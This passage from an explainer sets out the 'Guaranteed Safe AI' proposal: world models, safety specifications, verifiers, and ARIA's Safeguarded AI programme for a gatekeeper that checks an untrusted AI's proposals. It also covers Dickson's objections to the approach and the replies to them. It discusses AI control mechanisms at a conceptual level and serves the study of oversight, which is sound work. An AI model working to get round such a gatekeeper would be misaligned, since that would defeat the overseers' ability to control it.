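The most ambitious proposal in this area would extend such proofs from cars to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe an approach with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
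- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate

In the braking example, the world model is the set of equations for speed and distance, the specification is d > 0, and the verifier is whoever checks the algebra. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for systems whose effects are far more complicated. Since such systems are uncertain, the guarantee may be a probability:

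P(the specification holds, according to the world model) ≥ 1 − δ.

This resembles the bounds PRISM computes for a Markov decision process. It depends on the model but, unlike a test result, not on a sample of past inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests and red-teaming are not enough for powerful systems, because a system can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tried. They describe options for each component that range from weak to strong, and do not insist on the strongest everywhere.

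The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has turned the proposal into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed the £59 million programme, which had three parts when it launched in 2024. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages for writing world models and specifications, machine-learning researchers would train AI systems to produce solutions with certificates, and other teams would try the method on practical problems such as running an electricity grid. The programme is meant to produce a *gatekeeper*, which would check a powerful but untrusted AI's proposal for controlling some system and let the proposal take effect only if its certificate is valid.

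ARIA-funded work is still far from such a gatekeeper. The Oxford team working with PRISM has so far announced only its aims. Donaldson's Keystone project, which ARIA also funds, deals with the software that serves AI models, so it needs no model of the outside world.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson challenged the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He starts from the premise that a mathematical proof is about symbols. Whether the symbols match the world is an empirical question that no proof can settle. Conventional verification has the same limitation, but a processor is built to behave exactly as its manual describes, whereas a road or a human body is not.

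Dickson then argues that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. Proving that an AI system will not help create a dangerous virus would require a world model that predicts what a new molecule does inside a living person, which biologists can't do precisely enough. Even perfect equations would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and these are expensive or impossible to collect. He also doubts that AI will overcome these problems soon enough, because an AI able to model the world that well would already be powerful enough to pose the danger.

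Proponents accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The main reply to Dickson is that a model does not have to be exact to support a valid proof. It can be conservative, allowing for everything that might happen and more. Engineers certify bridges and aircraft this way, using safety margins instead of exact predictions. A deployed system can also compare its sensor readings with the range the model allows, and switch to a verified fallback if the readings fall outside that range.

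Whether this reply works depends on how much performance is lost to the margin, which is easy to calculate for the car. If nobody knows how slippery the road is, the engineer can assume a lower value of b.

| Assumed braking (m/s²) | Distance at which the network must hand over, at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 | 36 m |
| 3 | 70 m |
| 1 | 206 m |

The proof holds on any road where the brakes perform at least as well as assumed. If the assumed braking is 3, the car is more cautious but still useful. If it is 1, the car would be hard to drive in traffic. Nobody knows where to set the margin for a question such as whether a new molecule is harmful. A conservative model would have to treat almost every unfamiliar molecule as possibly dangerous, so the gatekeeper would reject nearly everything. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for open-ended biological or social harm, but much weaker for machines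 whose behavior engineers already know how to bound.

Checking the model against sensor readings helps only when the system has time to react. A car that detects ice when its wheels begin to slip may be unable to stop in time, and someone who releases a virus cannot take it back.

Events since 2024 favour the proponents on how much effort proofs take. Agents wrote millions of lines for a verification project on Signal in four weeks, which few people would have expected when Dickson wrote his essay. But the project's researchers still spent most of their effort deciding what to prove, even though they had a documented processor to model and a protocol that cryptographers had analysed for years. Making proofs easier to write does not provide the equations needed to model a virus or a crowd.
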